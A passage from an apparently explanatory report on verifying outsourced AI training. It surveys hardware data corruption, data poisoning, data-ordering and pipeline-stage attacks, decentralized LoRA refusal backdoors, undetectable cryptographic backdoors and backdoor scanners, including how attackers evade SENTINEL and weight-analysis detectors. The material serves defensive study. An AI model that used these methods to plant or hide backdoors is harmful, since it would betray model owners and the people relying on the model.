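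These faults are routine in very large runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to them during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six made up 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, a figure that *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) repeats. They include only the faults that stopped the job.

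ByteDance has since published a count that includes faults that did not stop a training job. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector inside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three had shown up as a training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. The rate fell as the company removed bad GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

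A small owner's job, however, is unlikely to have such a fault. At the same rate, if the insurer's fine-tuning took eight GPUs ten hours, the chance would be about 1 in 24,000, so a provider that blamed a large mismatch on bad hardware would be claiming that a rare event had occurred. This estimate assumes that the provider screens its GPUs as carefully as ByteDance does, and it excludes faults that ByteDance did not detect.

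Most real faults would be hard to spot from the loss. Ma and colleagues paired 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider with healthy ones and trained identical models on both. They used a compiler that fixes the order of operations, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference came from a fault. The error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the gradient's norm on the worst machine and stayed below 2% on most. During pretraining, the loss stayed similar to the loss on the healthy machines, but the weights drifted away from theirs. Fine-tuning went well on most of the faulty machines, but on some the loss jumped, and in some cases the fault ruined the weights completely.

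The damage from a fault also depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits at different points in two small language models during 1% of the training steps. In the forward pass, errors in the numbers that determine which other words each word draws on hardly changed the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in the backward pass did similar damage almost wherever they occurred. The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, far more than an occasional faulty operation would, so the ranking of locations is more informative than the size of the damage. The results still give an owner reason not to treat a normal-looking loss curve as proof that the forward pass was correct.

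Asking the provider to reproduce the fault is often inconclusive. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. When they replayed the work that had triggered alerts, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Testing the hardware when it was new would not have been enough either, because about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a flipped memory bit that those codes had missed.

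Lei and colleagues found that every incident they counted recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. A training record that names the device used for each step would therefore help to separate faults from attacks. Mismatches look like a defect if they follow one GPU from job to job, but not if they move between devices and keep pushing the model towards the same answer. However, the provider writes that record, so an attacker who controls the machines could blame the mismatches on a GPU that really is defective.

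The owner can repair a corrupted step in the same way whether the cause was an attack or a hardware fault. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that recomputing the latest step as soon as a detector flagged it largely repaired the damage. A verifier who finds the mismatch only after training has to discard everything that followed from it and have the provider rerun that part on different hardware. Penalties are harder to get right. OVIG penalises the provider if any replayed interval fails, and its allowance for wrongly rejecting honest work covers rounding differences but not broken chips, so an honest provider with one bad GPU could lose as much as a dishonest one.

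## Judging attackers with only partial control

A provider that runs the whole job can report any gradient it likes, but many attackers control much less. A contractor who labels the insurer's letters can change only the data. An intruder in the storage system may be able to change only the order of the letters, and a company that hosts a few layers of a network controls only those layers. An owner that defends against all of them as if they ran the whole job may pay for checks it doesn't need. But these limits often protect the owner less than one would expect.

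### Changing only the data

An attacker who can report any gradient can reproduce the effect of any poisoned batch by computing that batch's gradient and reporting it. An attacker who can only poison the data is more limited, because plausible data can produce only some gradients.

The one-weight model, which predicts w times x, shows why. Its gradient for one example is 2(wx − y)x, where y is the answer marked as correct. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker in the earlier example needed a gradient of 50 to move the weight from 1.0 to −4. A batch of examples with x = 1 gives that gradient only if their average answer is −24. Suppose real inputs lie between 0 and 2 and real answers between 0 and 10. The largest gradient a plausible batch can then give is 8, from x = 2 and y = 0, which moves the weight to 0.2. More batches like it bring the weight closer to zero but never below it, so the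 attacker cannot reach −4 with plausible data.

A language model's gradient has millions of numbers, and a data-only attacker has to produce them from real-looking letters and three permitted labels. It therefore can't replace the model in one step. But it doesn't need to reach one exact set of weights, since many different sets contain the same backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted theirs mainly with poisoned data. (How many poisoned documents this takes is a question about the finished model.)

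There is even a setting in which an attacker limited to data can do as much harm as one who forges gradients. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied personalized federated learning, where each user keeps its own data and trains a local model while a server maintains a global one. Training minimises

Σ L(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ λ(ρ − θₙ)²

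where θₙ is user n's local model, Dₙ is that user's data, L measures how badly the model fits the data, ρ is the global model and λ sets how strongly the local and global models pull on each other. In each round the server sends out ρ, the users adjust their local models, and each reports the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ). The server adds up these gradients and updates ρ.

Suppose one user wants to move the global model to a target of its choice. According to the theorem, it can do so by forging gradients if and only if it can get as close as it likes by inventing data and then following the protocol honestly. The theorem assumes that

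- each user's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck;
- the learning rate stays constant;
- the forged gradients settle towards a fixed value;
- a user who supplies enough data generated by some model gets a local model very close to it, whatever the other users supply (the paper calls this local PAC* learning).

The proof converts the forged gradient into a local model, then constructs data that produces that model. Suppose λ is 1 and three honest users have so much data that their local weights stay at 1.0. The attacker wants a global weight of 4. At that weight, each honest user reports a gradient of 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, for a total of 18, so the attacker must report −18 to hold the weight in place. A local weight of 13 gives this gradient, because 2 × (4 − 13) = −18. The attacker invents examples that fit y = 13x, such as an answer of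 26 for x = 2, and supplies enough of them to bring its local weight to about 13. The global weight settles at the average of 1, 1, 1 and 13, which is 4.

These answers would look strange next to the honest users' data. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single invented example is enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of users and its answer with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid such extreme inputs by spreading the attack over many examples, but the number of examples needed also grows with the square of the number of users.

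They also tested the attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 invented examples against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker made the invented examples from random images, so a person looking through the data would probably have noticed them.

The theorem does not carry over directly to one provider training one network. The insurer's job has no local models influencing a shared one, and a deep network's loss is not convex. Swapping two neurons also changes a network's weights without changing what it computes, so data can't identify a single set of weights, which the theorem requires. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that their theory essentially applies to a network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed, and they report a successful attack of that kind on an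 image classifier. Bouaziz and colleagues (2024) later studied how to turn gradient attacks into poisoned data for neural networks in the non-convex setting.

The theorem also describes the model that training eventually converges to when the attacker can invent unlimited data. The insurer's run has only 1,875 steps and 20,000 letters. A provider that controls the gradients can replace the model in the last step, without waiting for training to converge. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a dishonest labelling contractor is as dangerous as a dishonest provider, but an owner can't assume that an attacker is weak just because it controls only data.

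### Changing only the order

An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to choose the order of the examples. The order matters because each gradient depends on the weights produced by the previous step.

Suppose the one-weight model trains on two batches of one example each. Batch A has x = 1 with answer 2, and batch B has x = 2 with answer 3. Starting from 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.1, A moves the weight to 1.2 and B then moves it to 1.44. In the opposite order, B moves it to 1.4 and A then moves it to 1.52. If the program had computed both gradients at the starting weight, the result would have been 1.6 in either order. The difference from 1.6 depends on the order and is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it is usually small for any two steps, but an attacker can build it up over thousands of steps.

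In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used this effect to build attacks. Their attacker does not need to see the target model. It trains a smaller model on the same batches, uses that model's loss to estimate which examples are hard, and sorts the data by difficulty, for example from easy to hard. The attack code could be in the operating system's file handling, the disk, the storage manager or the program that samples the data.

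The table gives test accuracy on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one news article dataset (AG News). Each range covers four ways of sorting.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Same batches in a chosen order | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Same examples regrouped into chosen batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

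An owner would notice most of the damage in the last row. Even the low figures for the image datasets come from the first pass through the data, when the attacker was only observing. Accuracy then fell to nearly that of random guessing.

Reordering whole batches is less obvious, but it did much less harm when new batches were drawn for each pass, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points. The text classifier hardly suffered from reordered batches, whether or not they were redrawn. However, a brief attack can have a lasting effect. In one image experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only with the tenth pass, and accuracy was still 3% lower at the hundredth.

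They also planted backdoors using only genuine images with correct labels. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of images with the trigger would give, then searches random batches of clean images for one with a similar gradient. With a flag-like pattern across the whole image as the trigger and direct access to the model, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Without access to the model, the best result was 68%. A trigger of nine white lines, which changed the images by the same amount overall, worked on only 34% with access and 18% without. About 11% of images would have received the target label anyway. Results varied a lot with the choice of target label. In the 91% case, accuracy on normal images stayed within about two percentage points of normal training, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the backdoor.

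Besides reordering the data, this attack picks which clean examples to use and can repeat some or leave others out. Counting how often each example appears in a pass could expose it, but would not detect an attack that only changes the order.

A seed fixed by a trusted party prevents attacks through the data order, provided someone checks that the provider used it. Once the owner has committed to the dataset, the shuffling program and the seed, a verifier can regenerate the order of all 60,000 letters in the insurer's three passes without doing any training. Comparing that order with the provider's log is not enough, since the provider could log the correct order and train on another. The verifier has to replay training steps from the committed weights with the correct batches, which exposes a substituted batch in the same way as a forged gradient.

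The owner should also commit to the dataset before drawing the seed. Otherwise, a labelling contractor who knew the seed could place poisoned letters in the final training steps, when the model has little time left to unlearn them. Shumailov and colleagues likewise want developers to be able to show the source of the randomness used to select their batches.

### Sending one gradient among many

Large training jobs often use data parallelism, in which several workers hold copies of the same model, compute gradients on different examples and average the results. Researchers call a worker that may send anything *Byzantine*. Plain averaging gives such a worker complete control over the average. If nine honest workers report −3 and the tenth reports 527, the average is 50, which is the gradient that moved the weight from 1.0 to −4. The median of the ten reports would still be −3.

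Byzantine-robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of unusual gradients. One well-known rule, Krum (Blanchard et al., 2017), uses the reported gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Such rules work best when honest workers have similar data and therefore send similar gradients.

If honest participants differ, no rule can fully separate an attacker from an honest minority. Farhadkhani and colleagues used their theorem to turn an earlier impossibility result about forged models into one about poisoned data. If F of N participants are malicious, no learning rule can guarantee a global model closer to the honest participants' average than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two honest models. If ten insurers train together and two are malicious, that fraction is 2/8, or a quarter. Insurers that settle claims in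 very different ways therefore leave more room for an attack. If half or more of the participants are malicious, no rule can guarantee any limit on how far the global model is from the honest average.

Limiting each participant's influence still helps. In the example with the local weight of 13, the attacker could report −18 because the penalty grew with the square of the distance between the local and global models. If the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, no reported gradient can be longer than λ. When Farhadkhani and colleagues made this change, their gradient attack on the digit classifier failed against ten honest users. The equivalence theorem also covers this version, so if an attacker can't reach a target with limited gradients, they can't reach it with poisoned data either.

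For the insurer, robust averaging could help against an intruder who controls one of the provider's machines, but it gives no protection against a dishonest provider, which owns every worker and runs the averaging.

### Holding a few layers

Pipeline parallelism divides the model into groups of consecutive layers, called *stages*, and places each stage on a different machine. In the forward pass, each stage sends its output values, called activations, to the next one. In the backward pass, gradients for those activations travel in the opposite direction. A machine in the middle never receives the text of the prompts or the model's answers.

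In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a machine holding only part of a model can still plant a backdoor. They divided a language model with a billion weights into four stages and gave the attacker the second. Before the run, the attacker trained its own copy of the public starting model to answer dangerous requests when the prompt contained a trigger word, changing only the layers it would later hold. During the real run, which trained the model on finance, the attacker added the difference between the backdoored and original layers to its stage in ten small increments.

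The loss on held-out finance data hardly changed, but on dangerous prompts containing the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%, as judged by another language model. Making the changes gradually made them less visible and harder to remove. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of those prompts, whereas the same training removed it when the attacker had added the whole difference at the start.

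Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, and their attacker knew which layers it would receive. They did not test LoRA or any defence designed to stop the attack. Still, the experiment shows that an owner can't dismiss a participant as a threat just because it holds only a quarter of the model and sees no text.

A verifier that recomputes the weight updates as well as the gradients would find a mismatch at any step where the attacker had added part of the malicious change. Most steps would look honest, so the verifier would catch the attack only if it replayed one of the few altered steps.

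Robust averaging does not work between stages, because they hold different layers and their outputs are not comparable. *SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, checks the traffic between them instead. Several workers hold copies of each stage, and trusted machines called verifier nodes sit between the stages. A verifier node keeps a running average of the activations and gradients passing through it and flags any worker whose output is too far from that average. It measures the distance in four ways and sets the limits from the spread of earlier honest values. The system normally bans a worker after five violations, and each run of 100 clean steps cancels one.

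The verifier nodes don't repeat any of the training, so they can run on cheap processors without GPUs. In the main experiments, 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights. Without any checks, workers that sent zeros instead of activations raised the loss on held-out text from 3.82 to 11.76. With SENTINEL, the loss was 3.81. When 37.5% of the workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL caught 87% to 92% of them, depending on the dataset. In a larger test with 4 billion weights, it caught 69%, although the final loss was only about 0.05 higher than without an attack.

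SENTINEL detected none of the workers that reversed their gradients or flipped the signs of a random 1%, 10% or 30% of the values. The loss in those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack must be weak to escape detection, and prove that, under certain conditions, undetected changes can move the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the detection limit.

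That argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to ruin the training run. It is much less reassuring against backdoors, since Ersoy and colleagues planted one while the loss barely moved. In their set-up, each stage was also held by only one machine, so there would have been no honest copies to compare it with. Dolatabadi and colleagues place backdoors outside SENTINEL's scope.

SENTINEL also requires the verifier nodes and the workers holding the first and last layers to be honest, and training must start with a period in which every worker is honest (1,000 steps in the main experiments). After that, malicious workers must make up less than half of each stage. The 37.5% experiments put exactly three malicious workers among the eight at each stage, the most this rule allows. With the same share of attackers, random assignment would almost certainly put four or more in at least one stage.

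### Swapping adapters with neighbours

Organisations may want to fine-tune a model together without sharing data or relying on a central server. Each can train a small LoRA adapter on its own data, send it to a few neighbours and average the adapters it receives with its own. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested what one malicious participant could do in a group of 16, each with three neighbours. The attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a trigger word.

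After 24 rounds of swapping, the attacker's neighbours refused on average between 48% and 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. None of them had trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78%. The refusal rate in that setting stayed near normal for the first twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so an early test would have missed the attack.

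The CHORUS defence has each participant test the adapters it receives before averaging them. In one test, the participant writes a prompt with a few example exchanges, including one in which a request with an odd word is refused. It then makes a harmless request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. The participants who received the adapter share their results and reject it if a majority find that it refuses too often.

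The other test checks for a memorised refusal. The participants collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The increase is large for a clean adapter but small for a backdoored one, which already assigns its memorised phrase a high probability. Each participant divides this increase by the increase for its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. In runs with one to three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and the honest participants' ratios were at least 0.110.

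In the main setting, the two tests caught 90% and 92% of the attacker's adapters when used alone, and all of them when used together. Across all four combinations of model and dataset, CHORUS reduced the refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%, close to the rate with a perfect detector. It wrongly rejected up to 4.7% of honest adapters. The tests also made training take three to four times as long, which could be a serious drawback for participants that joined the group to save money.

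Biswas and colleagues designed CHORUS for refusal backdoors and assume that most of each participant's neighbours are honest, so with three neighbours, only one can be malicious. The threshold of 0.1 is very close to the lowest honest ratio, and another model might need a different threshold. If a backdoor made the insurer's model answer "pay", the first test would find no refusals to count, and the second would have very little text to examine. CHORUS also tests only how an adapter behaves, so a participant that skipped most of its training could still pass.

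## Estimating what shows in the finished model

Either an honest or a dishonest training run could have produced the insurer's weights file and the model's good test score. The insurer could still run the model on more inputs or study the weights.

### Test scores

Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a backdoored network can still reach state-of-the-art accuracy on the owner's test, first with a toy classifier of handwritten digits and then with the street-sign detector. The test data comes from the same source as the training data, so it rarely contains the trigger. If the odd phrase that makes the insurer's model answer "pay" appears by chance in one letter in a million, the chance of finding it in the 1,000 test letters is about 0.1%. Even then, it would change one answer and move the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

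Language models behave in the same way. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that, when a request contains certain trigger words, make a model leak data through its tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, while scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. On ordinary requests, triggers of two or three words activated by accident at most 0.3% of the time. An owner who tried 1,000 requests would see at most about three strange responses, and would have to recognise them among the model's ordinary errors.

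Su and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores would reveal a provider that alters gradients. Their attacker tries to change the model's answer on particular examples, a narrower aim than planting a backdoor. At each attacked step, it computes the honest gradient, then a second gradient from a batch that pairs the target example with a wrong answer, and adds a multiple of the second to the first. Su and colleagues compared honest and attacked runs of 10,000 steps for ResNet-152, an image classifier, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The attacker chose 10 target examples and manipulated 100 randomly selected steps for each. All 10 attacks succeeded on both models.

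| Model | Measure | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Correct on first guess | 93.14% | 93.06% |
| ResNet | Correct within five guesses | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| ResNet | Loss | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | Next token correct on first guess | 91.334% | 91.358% |
| Qwen3-4B | Next token correct within five guesses | 96.960% | 96.956% |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole sequence correct | 4.5% | 4.0% |

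ResNet lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen's first-guess accuracy rose slightly. On a test of 10,000 images, ResNet's loss would amount to eight images, but the score typically varies by about 0.25 points depending on which images are in the test. The insurer's test is a tenth that size, and at 90% agreement its typical error is about one point, so a change like ResNet's would be too small to detect.

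The experiment shows that a model can pass its benchmarks after a successful attack, but it is too small to show how often such attacks succeed. An attack that worked only 74% of the time would succeed ten times out of ten in about one in 20 such experiments. Su and colleagues also report one set of figures for each honest and attacked run, without the spread between repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the half-point drop in Qwen's whole-sequence score came from the attack or from chance.

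The attack's success also depends on the choice of targets. In a related test with 100 targets per model, the same kind of attack changed all of ResNet's answers and 86% of Qwen's when no verifier limited it. But Su and colleagues had picked examples where the model's correct answer was only just ahead of its second choice, and the attacker only had to reverse the two. A letter that the insurer's model confidently refuses would probably be harder to turn into a "pay". The attack also isn't especially brief, since the attacker altered up to 1,000 of the run's 10,000 steps if all ten targets shared one run.

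### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large training set does not dilute the effect of a few bad examples, at least for simple backdoors. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for how much text a model of a given size should get. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 72 models.

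Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

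The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to measure, but it is not very useful to an attacker, and anyone who triggered it would notice. Souly and colleagues therefore resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in some runs GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests without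 the trigger, and usually those with a similar phrase in its place, so an owner who guessed almost the right trigger would probably have seen only a refusal.

The fine-tuning experiment is the closest to the insurer's job. If a labelling contractor added 250 poisoned letters to the 20,000, the poisoned letters would make up just over 1% of the data. Collecting more clean letters would lower that share but not necessarily weaken the backdoor. The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour with one fixed trigger, so it can't be assumed to hold for other backdoors.

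The number of trigger examples needed stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow, but later work shows that it depends heavily on how complicated the trigger is. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights to respond to lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a high number in a single secret position. With 100 trigger examples, the models distinguished triggers from other lists with 53% to 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 10,000 examples, they reached 86% to 94%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and the models did no better than guessing even after 10,000 examples. Kaneko also tested triggers that required several phrases to appear together, and the number of examples needed rose with the number of phrases.

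### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, no practical test can detect a backdoor, provided certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For other models, the failures so far might only mean that the owner needs a better test.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" compares two training programs. An honest provider runs Train, which returns a classifier that answers yes or no. A dishonest provider runs Backdoor, which returns a secret key along with the classifier. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan-approval model, and the provider sells customers a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing the last digits of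 the amount they request.

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can distinguish a classifier made by Backdoor from one made by Train noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. With query (*black-box*) access, the program can only submit inputs and read the answers. With full (*white-box*) access, it also has the architecture, every weight and the training data.

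| The tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | The finished model |
| Full access | Random Fourier features (one hidden layer of cosines) | Certain lattice problems are hard | The random numbers that set the hidden layer |
| Full access | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Sparse PCA, a search for a faint pattern in noise, is hard | The random numbers that set the hidden layer |

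The query-access backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves exactly as before. When the attacker inserts one, the checker changes the model's answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

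Seeing some altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, so an inspector might notice it but still could not produce an input that sets it off.

The full-access backdoor is harder to build, and the proof covers much simpler models. A random Fourier feature network computes numbers of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

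where x is the input, g is a list of random weights, b is a random shift and g·x is their weighted sum. The program draws each g and b once and never trains them. It trains only a final layer, which multiplies each cosine by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means yes and a negative total means no.

The honest program draws each g from a normal distribution. The attacker draws from a different one that looks the same but depends on a secret list of numbers, k. For every g, the dot product g·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose three cosines are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and the final weights are 1, 2 and 1. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the model outputs yes. When the attacker adds k, the cosines become about −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, so the total is about −0.7 and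 the model outputs no.

Telling the two distributions apart without k is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard when they design encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Neither full-access proof covers a deep network trained from end to end, such as the insurer's. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive later ordinary training that changed the random weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later proofs for pretrained image networks and for a class of deep networks. The proof for deep networks holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. All these results assume an attacker who can construct the weights, as a provider can.

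### Why fixing the random numbers defeats the full-access backdoor

In the cosine construction, the attacker runs the declared algorithm on the owner's data and changes only the random draw. A verifier who took the hidden layer from the provider's record and retrained the final layer would find nothing wrong. Asking the provider to reveal its random numbers would not help either, because the proof shows that even a tester who sees them has no efficient way to tell that they are not random.

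The verifier has to check where the numbers came from. Suppose the owner publishes a seed and a standard random number generator before training, and the declared procedure uses them to set the hidden layer. Each g and b then has only one correct value, so the verifier can run the generator and compare its output with the provider's hidden layer, without any training. The numbers will differ if the provider has substituted its own draw. If they match, the provider has not planted k, because this construction allows k to be planted only in those numbers.

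The provider must not choose the seed or the generator, since it could design a generator that produces the planted pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure the randomness:

- the verifier supplies it;
- the provider proves that it drew the numbers correctly;
- several servers, at least one of them honest, produce it together.

A verifier must still check the rest of the run, because a provider that uses the right seed could plant an ordinary backdoor by forging a gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that cryptographic proofs of correct training would take the provider much more work than the training. They also note that this approach works only when the owner has specified the algorithm, not when the owner has hired the provider for the provider's expertise.

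To fix the randomness in training, the insurer has to fix the batch order, the dropout and, if it uses LoRA, the random starting values of the added weights. The other starting weights come from a public model, which the insurer can identify by its hash.

An attacker who controls only the data cannot hide a backdoor in this way. Kaneko argues that poisoned training teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn the same rule by the same method. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning also fails. In the experiment with the secret position, the defender's accuracy was 85% to 93%, almost the same as the attacker's. With the secret weighted sum, neither did better than chance.

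The defender needs examples of triggers, though, and the insurer has none. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing search method, which worked well for triggers made of up to eight phrases but mostly failed for ten. The search also used the response the attacker wanted, which an owner who suspects a backdoor would usually have to guess.

### Looking for a trigger nobody has told you about

The undetectability proofs describe the worst case, and most real attackers will probably use something simpler. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor the malicious response. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to produce text, looks for phrases that keep recurring, and checks whether any of them changes the model's outputs and internal attention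 as triggers do.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

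Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models were backdoored, the scanner would find about nine of them and also flag about 50 clean models, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false.

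Independent tests have since found attacks that the scanner misses. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released code on 30 models. The scanner ranked the true trigger first on a public backdoored model, but failed to extract the triggers from two other models, even though those triggers worked every time. Those two models were trained with the loss calculated only on the response, not on the prompt. That probably explains the failure, because such training does little to make a model memorise a trigger in the prompt. The insurer's job would probably also calculate the loss only on the response, which is "pay", "query" or "refuse".

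The scanner also flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour had no trigger, such as a consistent bias on one subject. It was not designed to find these, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. An insurer worried about a bias towards one repair shop might learn more from reading that text than from the scanner's result.

A trigger can also be a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, uses the positions of words as the trigger, so there may be no suspicious phrase to reconstruct.

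Picking a backdoor trigger out of a list of candidates seems easier than finding it from scratch. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), the true trigger ranked first among 192 candidates on every backdoored model tested. A search that started from random text and improved it step by step never reached the trigger, because small changes gave almost no hint of the right direction. The ranking method is therefore useful to an owner who already has a suspect phrase, perhaps from a rogue employee's files.

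The owner may be able to set off a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it studied. But similar phrases mostly didn't set off the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, so an owner can't count on finding a backdoor this way.

### Attackers who know the detector

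Khilar's method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the starting weights from the finished ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

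On two small language models, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An early version flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings, and a corrected version flagged none. Six is again a very small sample, since a method with a 30% false-alarm rate would flag none of the six about one time in eight. The models had well under a billion weights, and Khilar cites TrojAI, a large research programme on backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. The insurer would also need about five clean fine-tuned models, which it could not safely get from the provider it suspects.

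Khilar then tested two attacks on the method. In the first, the attacker excluded the layers that the method reads, and some beyond them, from the backdoor training and filled them with random changes of a normal size. The method found none of these triggers, and the backdoors worked every time. In the second, the attacker added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while the score stayed low. This also defeated the method without reducing the backdoor's success or the model's normal accuracy. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, which ranked first at some individual point in every penalised model, but other tokens ranked above it in the method's overall ranking. A provider could easily use the second attack because it controls the loss function.

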